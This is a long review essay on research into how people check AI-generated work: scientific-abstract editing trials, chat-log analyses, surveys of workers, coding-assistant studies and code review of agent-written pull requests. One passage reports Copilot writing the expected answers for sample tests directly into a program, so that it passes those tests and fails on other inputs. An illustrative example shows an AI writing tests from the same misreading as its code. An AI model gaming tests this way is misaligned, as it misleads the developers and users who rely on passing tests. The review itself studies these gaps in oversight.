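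Studies of naturally occurring errors also have mixed results. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), an editor examined short news videos that journalists had made with an AI tool and found 15 major errors. The tool had introduced 11 of them, and the journalists had filmed their videos without correcting the errors. The share of errors the journalists caught is unknown, because the count excludes any they had already corrected.

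Doctors reviewing AI-drafted notes of their appointments do correct substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* classified edits by content and found doctors correcting drug names, how often a patient should take a medicine and which side of the body a problem was on. *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors checking notes of their own appointments have an advantage over someone editing a stranger's abstract, because they were present for what the notes describe.

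### A design that would settle it

The simplest experiment to settle the question would repeat the abstract trial with planted errors. Researchers would put the same false claims into the human and AI versions of each abstract, vary the authorship label and the smoothness of the prose separately, and count both the errors participants catch and the correct statements they wrongly flag.

To measure checking, the software could show the extract one passage at a time, when the editor clicks on it, and record which passages each editor opens and for how long. This would distinguish editors who never opened the passage behind a false claim, and so didn't check it against the source, from those who read the passage but failed to detect the error. The bonus should also depend on accuracy, because editors have little reason to look anything up if reviewers mainly reward readable writing.

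Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a missing sentence saying that a method fails on large files. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to recognise what is absent. AI reviewers miss them too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions.

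Such a trial would need more people than the original, but not impossibly many. Suppose each editor gets three abstracts with two errors in each, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40%. If errors were independent, each group would need about 390 of them. But people who miss one error are more likely to miss another, and a moderate correlation of 0.2 doubles the requirement to about 780 errors, or 130 editors per group, compared with about 74 in the original trial.

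## What chat logs and workers' own reports say about checking

Logs of everyday conversations with AI provide the most direct evidence that effort moves away from checking. When Claude produces something that looks finished, such as a document or an app, users give more instructions and question the result less than in other conversations. But surveys suggest that much checking happens outside the chat, so the logs can't show whether people check less overall.

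### The AI Fluency Index

In Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), researchers at the company, which develops Claude, looked for 11 behaviours that they regard as signs of skill in working with AI. They took 9,830 conversations, each with several exchanges, from one week on the Claude.ai website. Eleven automated classifiers, all running on an older Claude model, read the conversations and recorded whether each behaviour appeared at least once. (The main text dates the sample to January 2026, but a footnote in the original version says January 2025. Anthropic gives 2026 in both places in a later copy.)

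In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude made an artifact, meaning a finished-looking product such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

| Behaviour | With an artifact | Without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refines the work over several messages | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Gives examples of good output | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
| Specifies a format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
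| Notes missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |
| Questions the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |

Few users visibly questioned Claude in either group, so drops of three to five percentage points are large relative to the starting rates. Fact-checking was 40% less common with an artifact, noting missing context was 25% less common, and questioning the reasoning was about a fifth less common. The drop in fact-checking amounts to about 45 of the 1,209 conversations. Chance is unlikely to explain any of the three drops in samples this large. Classifier errors are a bigger worry, because fact-checking is rare and Anthropic gives no error rates. If the classifier wrongly detected fact-checking in 3% of conversations, those errors would account for more than half of the 5.5% rate with an artifact.

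Of the four behaviours that became more common, only specifying a format is clearly about presentation. Someone who explains what a tax calculator is for, or supplies a worked example, is directing its content. Some of the rise in format requests is unsurprising, because someone who wants a slide deck is more likely to have a format to specify than someone asking why bread goes stale. The table is therefore better evidence of a move from evaluating to directing than of one from content to presentation. It also can't show how much effort people spent, because it counts a single request for a source the same as twenty.

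### Three explanations for the drop

Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may treat work that looks finished as finished, which would be a case of the fluency effect. Artifacts may also belong to tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing an app screen. Or users may test artifacts in ways the chat log doesn't record, such as running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

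The mix of tasks could explain the whole drop in fact-checking without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose people check facts in 12% of conversations about factual matters and 2% of those about design or code, whether or not the conversation produces an artifact. If factual matters make up 72% of conversations without artifacts and 35% of those with them, the overall rates would be 9.2% and 5.5%, the same as in the Index. Anthropic doesn't break the comparison down by task, so this explanation remains possible.

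Questioning also varies a lot with the task in other logs. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, taken from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. Where the answer contained something checkable and the user responded to it, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Among longer conversations, they then picked out the 10% with the highest share of such replies. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing request. This fits the task-based explanation, but people might instead question prose less because it reads well.

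The 28.7% is a share of replies and includes every correction and every "Are you sure?", so it is not comparable with the 8.7% of all conversations in the Index that contained a fact-check. People also chose to share many of the conversations behind the 28.7% publicly, perhaps because they had caught the AI in a mistake. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is weak verification, because the answer comes from the system that made the claim. Users often had little else to go on in the chat. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address.

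If people are checking artifacts elsewhere, a little extra checking would be enough to close the gap. They would need to have fact-checked the output outside the chat in about 45 more artifact conversations than the rate for other conversations would predict. That seems easy to reach for code and apps, since people usually run them. It is less obvious for reports, because wrong figures don't make a report any less usable as a document.

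The result also depends on what counts as an artifact. Anthropic (2026) introduced a classifier to label the output of each conversation in its June Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that report classed 93% of conversations as producing an artifact, compared with 12.3% in the Fluency Index. We can't assume that the drops in the Fluency Index also apply to this much broader category.

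### What people do when they keep going

The strongest pattern in the Index concerns iteration, where the user builds on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations with iteration (17.9%) as in those without (3.2%), and four times as likely to point out missing context.

Part of this follows from the definitions. Someone who asks Claude to justify an answer is usually building on that answer, so the question can make the conversation count as iterated. Longer conversations also leave more room for questions. If every message had a 2% chance of questioning the reasoning, 4% of two-message conversations and 18% of ten-message ones would include such a question, even though the people in them were equally critical. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* also raises the possibility that complex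 tasks call for both iteration and the other behaviours. So the result is a poor basis for telling people that sending more messages will make them check more.

Artifact conversations had more iteration, so one would expect users to question the reasoning more often in them. Based on the sample's overall rates for conversations with and without iteration, users would have done so in about 17% of artifact conversations, but they did so in 13%. This gap is the closest the Index comes to showing that effort moved from checking to polishing. To confirm that it did, someone would have to read the follow-up messages and count how many asked for changes to presentation, such as a different colour, and how many asked for changes to content, such as a missing function.

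*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, including those with too few exchanges for the Index. (Anthropic ran the classifiers and gave the Stanford researchers only aggregated results.) The AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2% of conversations overall, but in 58.7% of those about creating presentations, 53.3% of those about converting document formats and 42.9% of those about creating spreadsheets. Many people who want a finished-looking product therefore seem to do little directing or checking in the chat, and a sample limited to conversations with several exchanges misses some of them. A spreadsheet formula that leaves out a row is harder to spot than a crooked slide, though Shao and colleagues describe these as tasks where errors are easy to catch.

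People do get more involved when more is at stake. Shao and colleagues sorted conversations by the harm an error could do and by what the user mainly did with the output. Users kept the output unchanged in 21% of conversations at the lowest stakes and 13% at the highest, which covers irreversible work and work with major public, financial or legal impact. They asked for explanations in 11% of conversations at the second-highest level and 21% at the highest. At every level, users most often adapted the output, but that category doesn't separate changes in presentation from changes in content, so softening the tone of a contract and correcting its payment terms would both count.

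These figures also come from classifiers that had little testing. The researchers compared the AI's labels with their own on ten conversations per measure, found 56% agreement, and revised the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Perfect agreement on the conversations used for the revisions is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

Logs can also show how often users leave an AI's failures unchallenged. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for failures, which ranged from confident wrong answers to plausible replies that missed the user's goal. The model found a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. But most of the conversations had only one user message, so there was no later message in which the user could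 object. In longer conversations, users gave no overt sign in 50% of the cases with a failure. Even then, the log looks the same whether the user spotted the mistake and left or believed it.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The newer models failed much less often, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this part of the study can't show whether people now notice more or fewer errors.

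Anthropic planned to follow up the Index by comparing new users with experienced ones. A month later, its *Learning curves* (2026) reported that people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and handed over whole tasks less often. Claude also judged their conversations more successful, but the study didn't measure the 11 behaviours. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. These figures again show people directing the work, but not how much of the result they checked.

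### What knowledge workers report

Surveys can cover checking that doesn't appear in chat logs. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically (yes or no) and explained their answer. They also rated whether six mental activities took more or less effort with AI than without it: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. These come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals.

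Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples, but much of it wasn't verification. When Lee and colleagues introduced the idea, they mentioned checking the tone of an email as well as the accuracy of code. Participants also counted setting a goal or improving a prompt.

The written explanations are more useful for separating checks of content from changes to presentation. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing the output with outside sources, 23 described checking sources that the AI had cited, and 45 described adjusting the output's style. These counts don't show how long people spent on each task. One nurse checked a ChatGPT-written pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics against her hospital's guidelines. Another participant rewrote a paper abstract because the AI's draft included the boastful phrase "groundbreaking and fundamental analysis".

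Participants were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident in the AI, and more likely to when they were more confident in themselves. On a five-point scale, each extra point of confidence that the AI could do the task was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. An extra point of confidence in doing the task themselves was associated with 30% higher odds, and an extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with 36% higher odds. For a participant with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI would correspond to a 43% chance, and one more point of self-confidence in doing the task to a 66% chance.

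Lee and colleagues describe the remaining effort as shifting from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to integrating the AI's answers, and from carrying out tasks to "stewardship". They use "stewardship" to mean steering the AI and judging its output while remaining accountable for the work.

Effort can shift towards verification even when verification itself takes less effort than before. Participants said that evaluation took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples they rated, and more in 16%. For the other five activities, 69–79% of ratings were for less effort and 4–5% for more. Effort on evaluation thus seems to have fallen less than effort on the other activities, so its share of the total could grow. People may also do as much checking as before with less effort, since AI can make a check easier. Lee and colleagues also warn that some participants confused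 the effort of using the tool with the effort of thinking critically.

As reasons for not thinking critically, 83 participants cited trust in the AI or reliance on it, 58 cited difficulty inspecting the answer, 55 the triviality of the task and 44 lack of time. A sales representative with a daily quota said there wasn't much room to ponder the result. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns left verification to another part of the team. These accounts fit a reduction in effort better than a shift towards presentation, because people describe skipping the check rather than spending the time on appearance.

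*Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, a later article by Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues, summarises the survey as suggesting that people may review output less critically when a task seems unimportant and more thoroughly when the stakes are high. The logs in Shao and colleagues' study show a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the survey respondents were only describing how they would like to behave.

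### How often people say they check

Self-reports of how often people check vary widely. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified the information they received, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly, of whom 14 reported always verifying and 39 reported never doing so. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of employees who use AI rely on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

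These results conflict less than they seem to. Warren and colleagues asked separately about seven steps, such as looking for more information online or talking to an expert, and few people would answer "always" to a list like that. Someone who checks medical answers but not recipes could truthfully report checking selectively in one survey and relying on unchecked output in another. So none of these percentages is a good estimate of how much AI work goes unchecked.

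Warren and colleagues' respondents were also ambivalent about checking. On a five-point agreement scale, they averaged 3.4 for "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.1 for assuming that responses are accurate unless proven otherwise.

### Fitting the logs and the surveys together

The Index and the Lee survey can both be right, because the survey describes the kind of thinking people still do when they work with AI, while the Index measures how often some of that thinking appears in the chat. Warren and colleagues' respondents most often checked answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had written. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom. A chat log would miss most of these checks, including the nurse's comparison with her hospital's guidelines. Lee's participants also chose their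 own examples, and tasks that took some thought may be easier to remember, while the Index covers whatever people were doing in one week.

Neither the Index nor Lee's study can show that finished-looking output causes people to check less. The Index compares conversations that may involve different people and tasks, and it has no comparison with people working without AI. Lee's participants compared their work with and without AI, but from memory.

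The link between confidence in the AI and critical thinking could also have several explanations. Trust in the AI may lead people to stop checking. Trust may also come from earlier checking, since people who have checked fifty of its emails and found nothing wrong have good reason to trust the next one. And people who never check will rarely find the errors that would have lowered their confidence.

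A variant of the experiment proposed for abstracts could test whether a finished look changes what people check. Everyone would get the same AI answer, but half would see it as a formatted document and half as plain text in the chat. The researchers would record what each person looks up.

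## Writing code with an AI assistant

Programmers usually read and run code outside the chat, so some researchers have recorded their screens and eye movements rather than rely on chat logs. These recordings and separate surveys show programmers shifting time from writing code to directing an AI and checking its output, with little sign that they use the freed time for polishing. Whether they check more in total is less clear. Software can do some of the checking, but a program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing.

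### Two early studies of Copilot

GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, was one of the first widely used AI coding assistants. In 2022 it worked mainly as an autocomplete. When a programmer paused, it showed a suggestion in grey, which the programmer could accept with a key press. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers use Copilot for a coding task of up to 20 minutes. Each programmer then watched a recording of their session and labelled every part with one of 12 activities.

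Participants spent an average of 22.4% of the session thinking about and verifying Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Nobody did the task without Copilot, so the study can't show whether Copilot increased or reduced total checking.

Programmers often accepted a suggestion before they had properly checked it. Some wanted to see it with the colours that mark the parts of a program, which the grey preview lacked. Others wanted to see what came next, since a line may refer to a function that Copilot hasn't written yet. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 3.3 seconds verifying these suggestions before accepting them, or 15.2 seconds when later checks were included. The median rose less, from 2.0 to 6.5 seconds, so a few long checks account for much of the increase in the average. For suggestions that programmers had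 already checked before accepting, including later checks raised the average from 4.0 to 7.0 seconds.

Timing only the decision to accept a suggestion would therefore have greatly underestimated the time programmers spent checking. But when they put off checking a suggestion, they went straight on to check it only 53% of the time. The study doesn't establish how many of the other suggestions they ever checked.

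Eye-tracking results were less reassuring. Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, had 21 computer science students work on a text version of Minesweeper, and got usable eye-tracking data from 15. Each student spent 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 with a human partner. With the partner, the student spent half the time as the "driver", who types, and half as the "navigator", who watches for mistakes.

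| Role | Looks per piece of code | Total looking time per piece (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| With Copilot | 2.10 | 585 |
| Navigator for a human partner | 2.33 | 664 |
| Driver with a human partner | 2.38 | 696 |

Independent programmers rated the code from all three conditions as about equally readable, so readability probably doesn't explain why the students looked less at Copilot's code. Al Madi suggests automation bias as a possible reason, and saw some students accept Copilot's suggestions with little or no inspection.

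The navigator role is the fairer comparison, because drivers have to look at code while they type it. Looking time per piece was 12% lower with Copilot than for navigators, but students may have looked at code for just as long in total and had more of it to read. Over equal periods, they produced 19 lines with Copilot and 15 as navigators, so the same total looking time would have meant 21% less attention per line with Copilot. Finding a mistake in one of those lines still depends on the attention per line.

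### METR's trial of experienced developers

The best-known evidence on programmers' time comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

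Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

To see how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 74 screen recordings, 84 hours in all, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They instead spent time prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and were idle somewhat more. Waiting took about 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9%, or 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

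That 9% combines fixes to substance with fixes to presentation. One developer complained of having "more to fix up, in terms of code conventions, code style", while others spent time removing changes that the AI had made in the wrong places. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the trial also shows developers spending less time on testing. If so, they partly replaced one kind of checking with another. The drop in reading and searching may also matter, because a developer who reads the surrounding code before making a change can learn about an old exception that an AI would miss.

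Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. They may have overstated how much they checked, since the developers also wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. The changes they submitted looked similar in quality with and without AI.

AI code in 2025 didn't always look finished. In preliminary tests, Becker and colleagues found that AI agents working alone often got the core function right but left out documentation and important tests, and broke the projects' style rules. Fixing the presentation of such code was necessary because the projects wouldn't accept it otherwise.

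The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of speed. METR (2026) reported a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says newer models appear to cause "material acceleration".

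The follow-up measured how long tasks took but not how developers divided that time. That division has also become harder to measure, because developers who run several AI agents at once may check one agent's work while another is still writing code for a different task. Some developers also told METR that they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests depending on whether they could use AI, so a faster task may include either less or more verification.

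### From writing to supervising

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. In April, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. Vella and Blincoe call the work that partly replaces coding "supervisory engineering", meaning directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

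The engineers rated six tasks from 1 (much less time with AI) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning about the same. Vella and Blincoe grouped designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. The table covers the 88 people included in the comparison over time.

| Average rating | October 2024 | April 2025 |
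|---|---|---|
| Creation tasks | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| Verification tasks | 2.77 | 2.92 |

The gap between the two groups widened significantly, though neither group's change was significant on its own. This supports the idea that AI shifts effort, but towards substance rather than presentation. The survey had no question about formatting. Of the tasks it listed, refactoring is the closest to tidying up, and engineers said they spent less time on it with AI.

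Both averages for verification are still below 3, so the engineers didn't report spending more time on it than they would without AI, even if it now takes a larger share of their work. In April, reviewing was slightly above 3, at 3.16, but testing was 2.77. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers may not think of a quick judgment about an AI's suggestion as "testing" or "reviewing", in which case the ratings understate how much they check.

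Individual engineers reported opposite changes in how much they checked. One recalled using AI "with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier, while another said AI had increased the time spent asking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. Both surveys predate much of the spread of coding agents, which can write and revise whole features with little help.

How much of a task people hand over to AI may affect how much they have to check. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 48 freelancers doing tasks in engineering, data analysis, computation, writing and design. They could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter used AI. Those who used it for particular steps finished 24.3% faster than people working without it, while those who had it do the whole task took 17.7% longer, partly because they spent extra time reviewing and debugging.

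These percentages rest on very few people. A quarter of 48 is 12, and only about three of those 12 automated the whole task. They chose to do so, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they knew less about the work than the others. Someone who can't write a program unaided would probably take longer to debug one, so the slowdown may be due to their lack of knowledge rather than to automation.

In the recordings, skilled workers often stopped to check intermediate results, and did so more when a program had produced them. Someone who fills in a spreadsheet with a script sees only the finished sheet, not each number as they would when entering it by hand. This fits the idea that people check facts as they write, and need to add deliberate checks when software does the writing.

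### What software can check

Programmers have less presentation to polish than most people who edit AI output. A formatter can fix the spacing, indentation and line breaks in thousands of lines of code in seconds, and a linter flags other style problems and some likely mistakes. Choosing names and writing comments still takes judgment.

Good presentation can also make code easier to check. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, studied 16 programmers, most of them blind, who worked with Copilot through software that reads the screen aloud. The programmers moved from writing code to supervising the AI, but found its output hard to review. Sighted programmers can see a program's structure from its indentation and colour, while someone listening to the code has to work it out line by line.

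Software checks part of the substance too. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, rejects some mistakes, such as a misspelled function name. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Once someone has written a test, programmers can repeat it after every change with almost no effort. Readers of a market report can't run it to check a claim that sales rose by 12%.

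But a test covers only the inputs someone chose. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, 20 tests on random inputs have only an 18% chance of finding it, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Good testers do better by choosing awkward inputs, such as an empty list or the last day of February.

People can miss many errors even when they are free to run the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 participants, mostly students, to check and repair Copilot code that the researchers knew had bugs, in three small Java projects. Eleven participants praised the code's style or readability, and some rated it above human code. Participants often ran the program to look for faults, but those who didn't know that an AI had written the code fixed only 44.6% of the bugs, compared with 57.7% for those who knew.

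This result is compatible with the trial on scientific abstracts, which counted changes rather than repaired faults. In that trial, people who learned that a text was AI-written edited it slightly less, if anything. Tang and colleagues also found that informed participants searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. But the difference in bugs fixed is barely significant (p = 0.042), and the study had no human-written code for comparison.

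### A tidy function that is wrong

A made-up example shows how code can look good, pass its tests and still be wrong. A shop promises that customers can return an order up to 30 days after delivery. A programmer asks an AI for a function that applies the rule, and gets this:

```python
RETURN_WINDOW_DAYS = 30

def can_return(order, today):
    """Return True if the order is still within its return window."""
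    days_elapsed = (today - order.placed_on).days
    return days_elapsed <= RETURN_WINDOW_DAYS
```

The code is short, the names are clear and a formatter would change nothing. The AI also writes four tests, all for an order that a customer placed on 1 March and received on 8 March.

| Date of request | Days since order | Days since delivery | Function's answer | Answer the test expects | Shop's promise |
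|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 9 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 31 March | 30 | 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 April | 31 | 24 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 May | 61 | 54 | No | No | No |

All four tests pass, and they cover the days on either side of the limit, which is good practice. But the function counts from the order date instead of the delivery date, so on 1 April the shop would turn away a customer who still has six days left.

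More tests of this kind wouldn't help, because their expected answers would come from the same misreading. If someone later corrects the function to count from delivery, the faulty test for 1 April will fail, and a programmer in a hurry may mistake the correction for a bug and undo it.

Someone who compares the function with the shop's promise can find the mistake in seconds, because the name "placed_on" reveals it. The mistake would be harder to find if the AI had called the date "start". But the clear naming may also reassure someone who only skims the code. A single test written from the promise, without looking at the code, would probably have caught the mistake too.

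### What passing tests leave unchecked

If an AI misreads a requirement and writes both the code and the tests from that misreading, the tests can pass even though the code is wrong. Having a person write the tests separately reduces this risk. Suppose the AI and the person each misread 5% of requirements. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same requirement only 0.25% of the time. When only one of them misreads a requirement, a good test should fail and alert someone. If the AI writes both the code and the tests, up to 5% of requirements could be wrong with every test passing. In practice, people and AIs tend to misread the same ambiguous sentences, so the benefit of separate tests is smaller than this twentyfold difference.

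Code can also fit the tests too closely. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, Copilot had written the expected answers for the sample cases into the program instead of code to compute them. Such a program passes the sample cases but fails on almost any other input. Participants who noticed the fixed numbers were puzzled, and one at first assumed they had a special meaning.

Studies that use tests to decide when a task is finished also can't show how many problems the tests missed. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a 2022 experiment that timed 95 programmers until the small web server they were writing passed 12 tests. Programmers with Copilot took about 56% less time. Their pay depended on their speed, so they had little reason to look for problems that the tests didn't cover.

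Security problems are especially easy to miss in this way. Most tests check that a program does what it should in normal use, but attackers look for ways to make it do things it never should. A returns page could apply the 30-day rule correctly and still let any customer see other people's addresses by changing the order number in the URL.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant used a version of OpenAI's Codex that is now long out of date. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

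Later models write far better code, but working code can still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 200 feature requests from real projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure. The researchers chose requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code, so the failure rate on everyday tasks should be lower, and newer models may do better. Programmers can also write security tests, but only for attacks someone has thought of, which is one reason many projects have a second person review each change.

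## Reviewing code written by AI agents

In many software projects, someone other than the author must review a change before it is merged. AI agents now write a large share of these changes, often faster than people can read them. At one company that set out to double its developers' output, people reviewed and commented on a smaller share of the changes. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. There is little sign that human reviewers have shifted their attention from substance to presentation, although AI reviewers do seem to focus on conventions.

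### What code review is for

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, a person or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, which shows every line added or removed. Reviewers can comment on specific lines, ask for changes or approve the request, and someone then merges it into the shared code. Automated tests often run first, so part of the reviewer's job is to catch problems the tests miss.

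Besides finding faults, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists passing on knowledge, training newcomers, keeping a team aware of each other's work and controlling what enters the code as purposes of review. A team that skips review can lose these benefits even when the code works. For example, if an agent wrote the code and nobody read it closely, nobody will understand it when it breaks.

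*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) reports that, even before AI agents, most of the problems people fixed during review were not bugs but problems of evolvability, or how easily others can change the code later. Some of these problems, such as a misleading name, are substantive, while others, such as uneven spacing, affect only the code's appearance. A reviewer who comments on names therefore isn't necessarily polishing presentation.

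### What open-source records show

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among those with a review, 59% had comments only from AI, so people visibly took part in reviewing just 16% of all the pull requests.

These figures depend heavily on the project. Duma and colleagues also compared AI and human pull requests within the same repositories (a repository is a project's store of code). In those repositories, 29% of AI pull requests had no recorded review, while the figure for the remaining repositories works out at 74%. The 61% is therefore weak evidence of whether reviewers treat AI code differently from human code.

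| Within shared repositories | AI pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Some visible human participation | 30% | 31% |
| Human-only review, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that steer an agent | 26% | 2% |
| Human comments classed as "human review" | 66% | 94% |

People took part about equally often, but in different ways. A steering comment tells an AI assistant what to do, such as fix a failed style check. It can replace careful reading or result from it. A reviewer who tells an agent to handle an empty list has found a fault, so not all of the 26% is lost checking.

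The "human review" category is broad. Duma and colleagues sorted comments with text-matching rules and put every human comment that wasn't aimed at an agent or another automated tool into this category. It includes detailed criticism but also "done", "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). The researchers had tried to separate such short remarks from real evaluation, but the two overlapped in wording and annotators often disagreed. Even with the short remarks included, AI pull requests averaged only 0.43 "human review" comments, compared with 0.74 for human ones. Some of that gap may come from differences in the size or difficulty of the changes, which the study didn't control for.

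The records also leave out some checking. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review.

Agarwal and colleagues followed a different set of public projects over time. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

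Agent code could get more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether the developer who instructed the agent counts as an independent reviewer. The developer can read the code with fresh eyes because they didn't write it, but they wrote the instructions, so they may share the agent's misunderstanding of what the users need.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by another person, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced most of it. Among "fleet operators", who are at the heavily automated end of the sample,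 the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

### Whether reviewers get used to AI code

Reviewers may also become less thorough as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell over the first half of the year.

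Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers who had learned that agents were reliable would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. The drop in comments is weak evidence of less inspection, because even a reviewer who reads every line will write fewer comments if the code improves. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Planting the same faults in early and late pull requests would show whether reviewers had become less alert.

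These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, because a project can start reviewing more of its agents' pull requests while its regular reviewers say less about each one.

### What reviewers say they require

Many reviewers say they hold AI code to strict standards. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Of those surveyed, 61% said they required more evidence for AI code than for human code, 28% said about the same and 11% said less.

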